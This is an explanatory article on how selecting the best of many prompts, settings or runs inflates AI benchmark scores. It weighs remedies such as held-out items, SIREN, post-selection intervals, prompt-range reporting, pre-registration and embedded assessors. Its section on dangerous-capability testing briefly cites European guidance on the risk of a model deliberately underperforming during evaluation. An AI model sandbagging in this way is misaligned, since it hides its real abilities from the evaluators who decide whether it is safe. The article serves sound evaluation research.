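| Chance of finishing each attempt (γ) | Average attempts | Threshold (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.8 | 2.31 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.79 |
| 0.99 | 95 | 3.28 |

The four-point margin of 2.60 standard errors would pass the threshold for medical research but fail the other two. These papers contain no estimate of γ for AI developers, and without one the method replaces one unknown number with another. It may still be easier to study how developers work in general than to find out how many attempts they made to get a particular score.

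The model also assumes that researchers stop at the first significant result, because a stronger one would bring no extra reward. AI developers have an incentive to continue, since a higher score attracts more attention. Overlap between attempts matters less, because positive correlation only makes the threshold stricter than necessary, as it does with the Bonferroni correction.

The threshold doesn't correct for an attempt built from the lucky parts of earlier ones, because in the model every attempt is a new draw with the same small chance of passing. The prompt that combined ten lucky changes is no better than the original, but its margin is about 2.5 standard errors on average, so it would pass the 2.31 threshold about 60% of the time.

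## What a score is meant to measure, and when taking the best is legitimate

Whether choosing the best configuration is a mistake depends on the target quantity, the true value that the score should estimate. Every correction so far has dealt with luck. A developer with a benchmark of a million items could remove nearly all the luck from the best configuration's score and still mislead readers who take that score to describe something other than that configuration.

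Part of the target is the set of items. As with data noise, it matters whether the score is meant to apply beyond the benchmark's own questions, a distinction that NIST's 2026 guide AI 800-3 also draws, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. The other part is the configuration, for which developers and evaluators may have any of four targets in mind:

| Target quantity | Is choosing the best configuration an error? | Does family-wise correction help? |
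|---|---|---|
| Performance under one fixed protocol | Yes, since the protocol leaves nothing to choose | Nothing to correct if the developer kept to the protocol |
| Performance of the best setting a competent user could find | No, if users could make the same search | Partly: it limits lucky wins, but not inflated scores or unequal tuning |
| Typical performance across reasonable settings | Yes, however many items there are | No |
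| The most the model can do when pushed | No, finding the best is the purpose | No, and it can make a dangerous ability easier to miss |

One model can have four true scores on the same items. It might get 70% with the benchmark's official prompt, 73% with the best prompt a user could find, 69% on average over sensible prompts, and 85% with tools and many attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities "is really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it omits how the researchers elicited them.

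A fixed protocol makes scores easy to compare, but it can favour some models over others. The developer Minimax, cited by Epoch AI, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own programming interface and the standard one. Epoch AI says a standardised scaffold is usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do.

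The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, makes a different distinction in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It says that evaluators should always grade every model's answers in the same way, but that how far they should standardise prompts and settings depends on the evaluation's purpose, because a model's poor result with an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence of what it could do with a suitable one.

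### Tuning one model and leaving the other at its defaults

Suppose a new model and its rival are equally good. Each has a true score of 70% at its default setting, and tuning would raise either to 73%. The developer tries 12 configurations of the new model, finds the one that reaches 73%, and runs the rival once at its default setting. The two systems get different results on 12% of the items, as in the earlier four-point example.

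The true margin between these two configurations is three points. Bonferroni requires a margin of 2.64 standard errors for 12 configurations and 5.33 for a million. The standard error shrinks as the benchmark grows, so the tuned configuration becomes more and more likely to pass:

| Items | Expected margin (standard errors) | Chance of passing, corrected for 12 | Chance of passing, corrected for a million |
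|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.9 | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 3.9 | 89% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 6.1 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 8.7 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

None of these passes is a false positive, but all three points come from the developer's tuning. A stricter threshold only increases the number of items needed to pass. It would increase that number equally for a model that was three points better with both systems tuned, because the test uses only the scores.

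The developer can solve the problem by giving the rival the same search. If the developer also runs the rival in 12 configurations, the rival's best configuration has a true score of 73%, and the true margin falls to zero. The comparison then tests the null hypothesis readers care about, that the new model is no better than the rival when both are tuned. Luck still inflates both best scores, but by similar amounts, so most of the inflation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

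In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared their own program, Orcetra, with two established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon. Orcetra tries many standard prediction models on a table of data and keeps the best. The comparison used 513 datasets with a nominal limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra won on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%. The smallest p-value they reported for Orcetra's early wins was about 10⁻⁴⁵, which would stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for 10⁴³ tests.

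The comparison was unfair in two ways. Orcetra checked the elapsed time only before starting each model, so it ran for a median of 120 seconds, against 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. It also picked its best model by looking at the test data, which the other two programs used only once. Zhang and Zhao then reran part of the comparison with an enforced time limit, equal shares of the machine and separate data for choosing the model. Orcetra's win rate on those datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, about the one-third expected if all three programs were equally good, and Orcetra was no longer significantly different from either of the others.

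Choosing on the test data accounted for only 4.8 points of that 25-point fall, and unequal computing time accounted for most of the rest. A perfect correction for selection would therefore have removed about a fifth of the fall.

Giving every model the same advantage can inflate all the scores without changing the ranking. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 conventional image and language models. For each of 40 pairings of a model design with a benchmark, they repeatedly chose the best of 30 combinations of training settings, using either separate validation data or the test data itself. Tuning on the test data raised the scores but hardly changed the rankings when every model was tuned this way. Fregonara and colleagues still consider it unfair to compare a model tuned on the test data with others tuned on validation data.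 The settings were drawn at random, so rankings may be less stable when a person refines prompts after seeing each score.

Developers also have to decide what to equalise when they compare models. If a developer tries 12 configurations on each model but wrote all 12 prompts with its own model in mind, the search is not equal. Equal computing budgets allow more attempts for a model that needs less compute, which is reasonable if users have fixed budgets too. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) shows that this choice can matter for optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Muon did better than the other optimisers in all four tests when each had the same amount of data, but with equal time the ranking depended on details such as model size and the software implementation. The paper recommends equal opportunities for tuning and a frozen test evaluation.

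### The case for and against reporting the best setting

A company that builds a product on a model will also rewrite its prompt until it works, so a score from an untuned default prompt may understate the performance the company will get. A developer also knows its model better than an outside evaluator does, and may know that it needs a certain format or enough tokens to reason. When the favourable setting is built into the product, as OpenAI says the context management it used on ARC-AGI-3 is, users get the benefit without having to search for it.

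The main objection is that users don't have the benchmark's answers. The developer can score 12 prompts on 500 items because the benchmark has an answer key, but a user with a new task may have a few dozen solved examples, or none.

We can estimate roughly how much this matters with the simple model of skill and luck from the section on inflation. Suppose the 12 configurations have true scores that average 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise in their scores has a correlation of 0.8. A developer who chooses on 500 items gets a configuration with a true score of about 73.0% and publishes a score of about 73.6%. A user who chooses on 30 solved examples gets a true score of about 71.5%. A user with no examples picks blindly and gets 70% on average.

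So only 0.6 points of the published score come from luck, and scoring the winner on new items would remove them. The other three points are real, but the user with 30 examples gets only half of them. Even that assumes the same configurations work best for the user's task, which is doubtful for a prompt that exploits a peculiarity of the benchmark.

It is therefore fair to report the best setting to readers who can copy it or run a similar search. When models are compared, each needs the same search. The average over reasonable settings is a better guide for someone who will type ordinary requests into a chat window.

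### Typical performance

The score of the best of several settings overstates typical performance even when that score is accurate. In the example, the best configuration is about three points better than the average one, and adding items only makes the estimate of that difference more precise. Family-wise correction doesn't help here because the difference is real. An evaluator who wants the typical score has to choose a range of reasonable settings and average over them.

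*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the best case, the average and the worst case can be. The Google researchers collected 136 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Each task has four closely related versions, making 544 questions, and the researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

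The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Each model also had 16 attempts at each task, four at each version of it. All five scored 100% when one success in 16 was enough, and they averaged 86% when all 16 attempts had to be right.

For each of the four versions, Kelly and colleagues calculate the chance that four answers drawn at random from the model's six are all correct. They then multiply the four results to get the strictest figure. One wrong answer in six cuts a version's figure from 1 to 1/3.

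If every attempt independently had a 97% chance of success, all 16 attempts would succeed only 61% of the time. If the model instead answered 97% of versions correctly every time and the rest wrongly every time, all four versions of a task would succeed 89% of the time. The observed 86% is much closer to the second figure, which suggests that the best models' errors come mostly from particular versions they repeatedly get wrong. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the tasks with any error had errors in only one version. An evaluator who repeated a single version many times would miss most of these failures.

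The single-try average describes typical performance. The 16-out-of-16 figure matters more to someone automating a job where any mistake has serious consequences. The International Network similarly suggests using average accuracy for the typical case and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

Even the single-try scores come from a favourable setting, because Kelly and colleagues' main results use the highest reasoning effort they tested for each model. They also ran the models at low effort:

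| Model | Single try, highest effort | All 16 right, highest effort | All 16 right, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% |

At low effort, the average rate of being right all 16 times falls from 86% to 75%, and Gemini 4 Neon replaces GPT-6.2 Astra in first place. Knowing how reliable these models are in practice would therefore require knowing which effort levels people use.

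Kelly and colleagues kept only exam questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The four versions can also differ in their details and answers, so the results reflect both sensitivity to wording and differences between questions. Individual volunteers working without tools also made errors, answering 90.8% of the original versions correctly.

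### Dangerous capabilities

When evaluators test whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the more dangerous mistake is a score that is too low. Suppose they treat a 20% success rate on a set of tasks as a warning sign, and the model solves 5% of the tasks with a plain prompt but 30% with good tools and instructions. A test of 500 tasks with the plain prompt would put the success rate at 5%, give or take two points. That estimate is precise and well below the warning level, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

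Family-wise correction makes evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Suppose they try 12 configurations and only one brings out the ability. That configuration's expected score is 2.5 standard errors above the level that counts as harmless. Evaluators would miss the ability about 20% of the time at the ordinary threshold of 1.64, and 55% of the time at the corrected threshold of 2.64. The correction protects against false alarms, which evaluators can usually check by running the suspicious configuration again.

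A safer approach is for evaluators to assume that the ability is present, and declare the model safe only if all 12 configurations score significantly below the warning level, each tested at 5%. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests. If at least one configuration truly reaches the warning level, the evaluators would wrongly declare the model safe only if that configuration scored significantly below the level by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. But this guarantee covers only the 12 configurations tested, and an attacker might find another that reaches the warning level.

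For this reason, official guidance concentrates on how hard evaluators try. Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities after training, and under-elicitation means doing too little of it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, asks developers of the most advanced models to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of a model deliberately underperforming. Developers should also give testing teams access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power and engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the score. The code says at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

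In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The institute's own teams use a shared checklist and report failed attempts as well as successful ones. *Frontier Lag* credits Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, with observing that models which fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed with better elicitation.

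In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the published practices of eight developers with the European requirement. It noted that some tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Such a figure would be misleading if presented as ordinary accuracy, but it is a sensible measure of risk if an attacker can try five times and recognise a success.

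Testing for the most a model can do still needs a limit on effort, since a team with unlimited time and money could always try something else. Under the European code, developers should be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model. The AI Security Institute likewise considers how much skill, knowledge and computing power different attackers would have.

The International Network warns that elicitation can also make a score overstate the model's ability, because evaluators may overfit the prompt to particular tasks. It advises them to tune on different items from those used for the final result and to record every setting they try, including the ones they discard.

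## Ways of reporting that deal with selection directly

The simplest way to deal with selection is to choose the configuration on some items and score it once on the rest. The luck that helped a configuration win does not carry over to the held-out items, so its score there is right on average. This works no matter how the developer searched for the configuration. Even the earlier prompt that combined ten lucky changes would, on average, score no higher than the original on held-out items.

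### The cost of holding items back

If the true accuracy is 70%, using 100 of 500 items to choose the configuration leaves 400 for the reported score and raises its standard error from 2.05 to 2.29 points. The developer is also less likely to choose the best configuration, because scores on 100 items are noisier than scores on 500. The table applies the earlier model of skill and luck to 20 configurations, with a spread in true scores of 2 points and a noise correlation of 0.8.

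| Items for choosing | Items for scoring | True lead of the chosen configuration over the average (points) | Standard error of its score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 2.6 | 2.29 |
| 250 | 250 | 3.1 | 2.90 |
| 400 | 100 | 3.3 | 4.58 |

Choosing on all 500 items would give a lead of 3.4 points but leave no items to score the winner on. The loss from splitting the data can be larger when the data are noisier. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) simulated a job-training experiment at 13 sites. Picking the best site using half the data instead of all of it cut the average benefit of the chosen site by more than 25%.

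Whether it is better to split the items or to use them all with a max-statistic correction depends partly on how much the configurations differ in quality. In the earlier comparison, the two systems differ on 12% of the items. On 400 held-out items, the new model needs a margin of 2.8 points to pass at the 5% level. With all 500 items and a correction for 20 configurations whose margins have a correlation of 0.8, it needs 3.6 points. But if the configurations are equally good, luck adds about 1.3 points to the winning margin. The correction is then more sensitive, because a true advantage of 2.3 points gives an even chance of passing, compared with 2.8 points for splitting. Splitting is more sensitive if one configuration is so far ahead that the other 100 items reliably identify it. It is also the only one of the two methods that works when there was no fixed list of configurations.

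Held-out scoring fails if the developer looks at the held-out results more than once. A developer disappointed by the first score might try the runner-up on the same 400 items and publish the better result. If the two configurations are equally good, this raises the published score by an average of 0.6 points when the noise correlation is 0.8, and 0.9 points when it is 0.5. Reusing the items across releases has the same effect more slowly, because a developer who keeps whichever prompts did well on last year's held-out items is tuning on those items. The reusable holdout can limit the resulting bias but not eliminate it.

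Contamination is harder to fix, because if a model saw the benchmark's answers in training, both parts of the split will be too easy and their scores will agree. Agents with web access can also look up answers during the test. Epoch AI warns that an agent may find the original dataset or a site that hosts parts of it, so evaluators have to keep updating a list of blocked sites. Related items, such as several bugs from one program, can also leak information, so the developer should keep them on the same side of the split.

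### SIREN: averaging over many splits

A single split can be lucky or unlucky. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes a method called SIREN that averages over several. It works as follows:

1. Finish the search on a separate set of development items, and freeze a shortlist of candidate configurations.
2. Randomly divide a fresh pool of items into a choosing half and a scoring half.
3. Score every candidate on the choosing half, and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. A candidate with score s gets a weight proportional to e^(s/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature (unrelated to a model's decoding temperature).
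4. Score every candidate on the scoring half, and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap over items.

Each item affects the result through the weights when it is in the choosing half and through the scores when it is in the scoring half. SIREN combines both effects into one number per item. In each of 2,000 rounds, it multiplies these numbers by random draws from a normal distribution and adds them up, to estimate how much the result would vary with other items. Within a round, each item gets the same draw for every model and search budget, which preserves the correlation between their results. For intervals that hold for all models and budgets at once, SIREN uses the largest deviation in each round, as a max-statistic correction does.

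The simulations show what goes wrong without such a method. In one simulation, two developers had equally good systems, with a true accuracy of about 59.6% on 500 items. The first tried 50 configurations, the second tried three, and each reported its best score. The first developer's score was too high by 4.0 points and the second's by 1.5, and the first came out ahead 94% of the time. SIREN's estimates for the larger search were off by 0.3 points. In a similar simulation with 50 equally good candidates, the ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, and whenever it missed, the whole interval was above the true value.

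SIREN was also tested on real models, in 176 combinations of eleven open models, two MMLU-Pro subjects (mathematics and law), two automated search methods and four search budgets. These results need more careful reading because the reference value for each combination was the long-run result of SIREN's own weighting rule. The best candidate's score was above that reference by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. Using the best candidate's score led to the right conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 109 of the 176 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN.

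Most of that gap comes from SIREN's weighting rather than luck. The experiments set τ to 1, and accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so the weights are almost equal. A candidate with 40% accuracy gets only 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. SIREN therefore reported something close to the plain average of the shortlist. For example, the best candidate for Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.4% on mathematics, but SIREN reported 21.3%. Repeatedly choosing the best candidate on one half of the data and scoring it on the other half gave 32.3%, so almost none of the 11-point difference was inflation, and a user who receives the winning prompt should expect about 32%.

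An appendix measures each way of reporting against its own target, which is a fairer comparison. By that measure, reporting the best candidate was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and both were right about tuning in 165 of 176 cases. However, the check treats the observed questions as the whole population, so it can't detect luck in which questions the benchmark included.

A developer can make SIREN favour the winner by lowering τ, but going as far as picking the single best candidate loses the mathematical guarantee. The guarantee requires a smooth weighting rule, in which a tiny change in scores causes only a tiny change in weights, and a one-item difference can switch the winner. In simulations with two candidates of nearly equal quality, the 95% intervals covered their target as little as 89.8% of the time when the rule picked the single best candidate, compared with 93.7%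 to 96.0% for smooth weights.

The guarantee also covers only how the frozen shortlist would perform on new items, not what the search would have found if the developer had started again. For an automated search, nested cross-validation can estimate how well the results of a fresh search would perform. The developer divides the items into five parts, reruns the whole search five times with a different part left out each time, and scores each result on the part left out. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* tried this for one model on law questions, with four random seeds per part, which took 20 complete searches. The average was 32.4%, close to SIREN's 32.7%, but one configuration of one experiment does not establish that the two methods generally agree. Nested cross-validation also doesn't work when a person refines the prompts by hand, because nobody can rerun that search from scratch.

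### Intervals for a winner chosen on all the items

Developers who can't spare any items can instead choose a configuration on the whole benchmark and calculate an interval that accounts for the choice. The max-statistic limits in the earlier example do this by covering all 20 configurations at once. Andrews and colleagues offer intervals for the winner alone. They also correct the winner's score, using an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low.

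The conditional interval accounts for the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. Given that a configuration won, its score must be above a cutoff, so the score follows a bell curve with the lower part removed. The interval contains the true accuracies for which the observed score would be unsurprising under that truncated curve. If the winner is far ahead, the cutoff removes almost none of the curve, and the interval is nearly the same as the ordinary one. If the lead is tiny, the observed score is just above the cutoff, where a much worse configuration would also score if it happened to win, so the interval extends to much lower accuracies.

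Suppose the winner scores 74% on 500 items with a standard error of 2 points, and the noise in any two of the 20 scores has a correlation of 0.8. The ordinary lower 95% limit is 70.7%. The other limits are:

| Lead over the runner-up | Conditional lower limit | Max-statistic lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 61.8% | 69.3% |
| 3 items | 69.4% | 69.3% |
| 10 items | 70.7% | 69.3% |

The conditional limit is better than the max-statistic limit when there is a clear winner, but it is useless when the top configurations nearly tie. Unlike the max-statistic limit, it is guaranteed to hold at least 95% of the time among the cases in which this particular configuration wins.

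Few readers need that guarantee, and Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid interval by default. It first builds max-statistic intervals for all the candidates, using a small part of the allowed error, and then applies the conditional correction within them, which prevents the extreme widths. In their study of American neighbourhoods chosen for children's later incomes, the average interval was 1.1 percentile points wide with no correction, 3.6 with the hybrid method and 21.5 with the conditional one. The average estimated gain from moving to the chosen neighbourhoods fell from 12.3 percentile points to 10.3 with the hybrid method.

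Correcting for selection does not always shrink the best result much. In the real job-training experiment, a centre in San Jose raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while results at the other 12 sites were unimpressive. An attempt to copy the programme at 12 new sites found an average loss of $1,135. The corrected intervals for San Jose were close to the ordinary ones, so the winner's curse (luck in the selection) can't explain the failure on its own, even though in simulations based on the experiment, ordinary 95% intervals for the best site contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. The programme probably worked in San Jose for reasons that did not apply at the new sites. A prompt tuned on one benchmark carries the same risk when it is used on a new task.

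*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduces the "zoom correction", which focuses on configurations that could plausibly be the best, so adding clearly worse ones hardly widens the confidence interval. The method works with any pattern of correlation between scores, and its simplest version is a Bonferroni correction that leaves out configurations far behind the leader.

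For the lower limit, though, a candidate starts to drop out only when it trails the winner by more than four times the half-width of the Bonferroni interval, which is 24 points with 20 configurations and a standard error of 2 points. Scaffolds can differ by that much, but prompts seldom do. For 20 similar prompts, the simple version gives exactly the Bonferroni interval, and a developer with the item-level results would do better to use a version that accounts for the correlation between the prompts' scores.

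Another option is to use Bayesian methods, which shrink the winner's score towards the average by an amount that depends on how much the true scores are assumed to vary. The skill-and-luck model does the same when it divides the winner's lead into a real part and inflation. The correction is reliable only if the assumed distribution of true scores is accurate. When Andrews and colleagues simulated neighbourhood data whose true values did not follow a bell curve, nominal 95% Bayesian intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the city.

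### When the inflated score belongs to the comparator

Selection can work against a false claim. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer who picks the best of several models on a set of items, trains an update to it, and wants to know whether the update is better. The usual advice is to test both on new items, but reusing the original items makes the update look worse, because selection inflated the old model's score on them.

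Chen and Li prove that reusing the original items is safe for this purpose. Their test counts the items that the update fixes and the items that it breaks, and compares the split with what fair coin tosses would produce. The chance of accepting an update that is no better stays at or below 5%, however strongly the candidates' errors are correlated. Reuse also requires fewer new answers, because the developer already has the old model's answers. With 256 new answers, the developer can make 256 paired comparisons on old items but only 128 on new ones, which both models must answer.

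However, the inflation makes real improvements harder to detect. In Chen and Li's experiments, reuse understated the update's gain by 1.1 to 1.8 points on average. Whether the extra comparisons make up for this depends on the case. Their method adds some new items when the budget allows. In two experiments planned in advance, final accuracy with this method was 0.23 points higher in one and 0.22 points lower in the other than with testing only on new items, and neither difference was significant. In an analysis of 112 earlier updates, all of which had helped, their method accepted 99 and testing on new items accepted 86.

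The proof requires the developer to fix the recipe for the update before seeing the selection scores, and it covers only one update. If a developer trains 20 updates and reports the best, selection again inflates the score, this time in the new model's favor. The result also gives no corrected score for either model, so it supports the claim that an update is better but doesn't measure the size of the improvement.

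### Reporting a range of prompts

If readers want to know how a model usually performs, the developer can report the spread of scores over many prompts. No correction for selection is needed, because the developer isn't picking out the best score. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest using the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for what someone unfamiliar with prompting might get.

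The obstacle is cost. Running 100 prompt templates on the 14,042 questions of MMLU takes 1.4 million answers. The researchers' method, PromptEval, estimates the spread from about 28,000, the cost of two ordinary runs. Each template answers around 281 questions, and each question goes to about two templates. A statistical model borrowed from school testing then fills in the missing answers. In its basic form, it gives each template a strength θ and each question a difficulty β, and the probability of a correct answer is

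1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A template that was given hard questions by chance therefore does not score lower because of them. Without such a model, each template's score would have a standard error of about 2.7 points with 281 questions, and the templates would look more different than they are.

That saving depends on having many questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* applied its own version of PromptEval to shortlists of six candidates on 1,251 mathematics questions. With 5% of the answers, or about 375, the estimates of the best candidate's score were more than 8 points below the reference.

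The top of the range is still subject to the winner's curse. If 100 equally good prompts are tested on the same 500 items, with a noise correlation of 0.8, the 95th percentile of their scores will be about 1.5 points above the median by chance. The median is the safer headline figure because it doesn't have this bias.

Testing every model on the same pool of prompts is also fairer than testing them all on a single prompt. Polo and colleagues cite earlier research in which how well a template worked with one model only weakly predicted how well it worked with another, so any single template may favour one model by accident. But a developer who writes the pool can fill it with prompts that suit its own model, which can shift the whole distribution, including the median.

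Later research applies the idea to the wording of questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends testing each question in several wordings and reporting three figures: the share of questions a model gets right in every wording, the average share of wordings it gets right, and the share of questions it gets right in at least one wording. A model that answers seven of ten wordings correctly scores 0, 0.7 and 1 on that question, and publishing all three figures prevents a developer from presenting only the most flattering.

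### Publishing and registering configurations

A developer who publishes the item-by-item results of every configuration lets readers choose whether to run a max-statistic correction, calculate a hybrid interval, or take the median. Readers can also check whether the comparator had as many attempts as the new model. Storing the files costs little compared with the runs, but publishing them can expose private prompts and, on a benchmark with secret items, the questions.

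Readers still have to trust that the list is complete. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering a clinical trial before enrolling patients. An AI developer could publish the list of configurations, the comparator's settings, the test items and the scoring rule before running anything. To keep the prompts private until launch, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing them, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

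Registration protects a benchmark less well than a trial. A medical researcher can't find out how patients will respond before treating them, but a developer can run a public benchmark in private, find the best of 20 prompts, and then register that prompt as its only one. The developer would then follow the published plan exactly, and the score would be just as inflated as it would be without registration. Registration therefore works best when the developer can't see the test items until the plan is public, as with the games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished.

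### Outside evaluators and assessors inside the company

A third party can take the choice of configuration away from the developer by running every model with the same evaluation software, or harness. This mainly addresses unequal tuning. Epoch AI warns that adapting the harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the benchmark.

A common harness can still be unfair by accident. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer programming interface instead of the standard one that most evaluators use. Companies that host open models also serve new releases noticeably worse than established ones, just when demand for independent scores is highest. Evaluators sensibly look for such faults by adjusting their setup until it reproduces known scores. But if the known score is the developer's own, an evaluator who stops adjusting once they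 match it may reproduce the developer's selection too.

An outside evaluator also cannot see what happened before it received the model. A developer can privately run a public harness on 27 variants and release the one that scores highest, and only someone inside the company could detect this.

Two companies have recently given outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for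 delays.

Assessors could help with selective reporting only if they could see the logs of discarded evaluation runs. Neither "employee-like access" nor "an agreed scope" necessarily includes those logs, and an assessor whose task is to study dangerous behaviour may have no reason to look at how the configuration behind a coding score was chosen.

If the logs were in scope, an assessor could count the configurations, measure how closely their results agree, and publish only the corrected critical value and the number of attempts on each side. Outsiders could then judge the margin without seeing any private prompts. The logs would have to record every run automatically, because an assessor can't count runs that staff made on a system without logging.

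### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Harms it addresses | What the developer must disclose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | False claims and inflated scores | Which items were held out, and how often they were scored | A noisier score and a less reliable choice |
| SIREN | False claims and inflated scores, for a frozen shortlist | The shortlist, the weighting rule and the item-level results | Extra items, and a score for a weighted mixture instead of the winner |
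| Post-selection intervals | False claims and inflated scores, for a fixed list | Item-level results for every configuration | Wide intervals when the leaders are close |
| Distribution over prompts | Inflated scores, if the median is the headline; unequal tuning in part | The pool of prompts and how it was chosen | More runs, and less information about the best setting |
| Publishing every configuration | None directly, but readers can check for all three | All settings and item-level results | Loss of private prompts or secret items |
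| Registration in advance | False claims and inflated scores, if the developer cannot test first | The full plan, or a hash of it, before any run | No freedom to change the headline configuration later |
| Common harness run by a third party | Unequal tuning, and inflation from choosing settings | Access to the model | Delay, and scores that may understate some models |
| Embedded assessors | Potentially all three, if they can see discarded runs | Complete logs, to the assessors only | Staff time, and reliance on the agreed scope |
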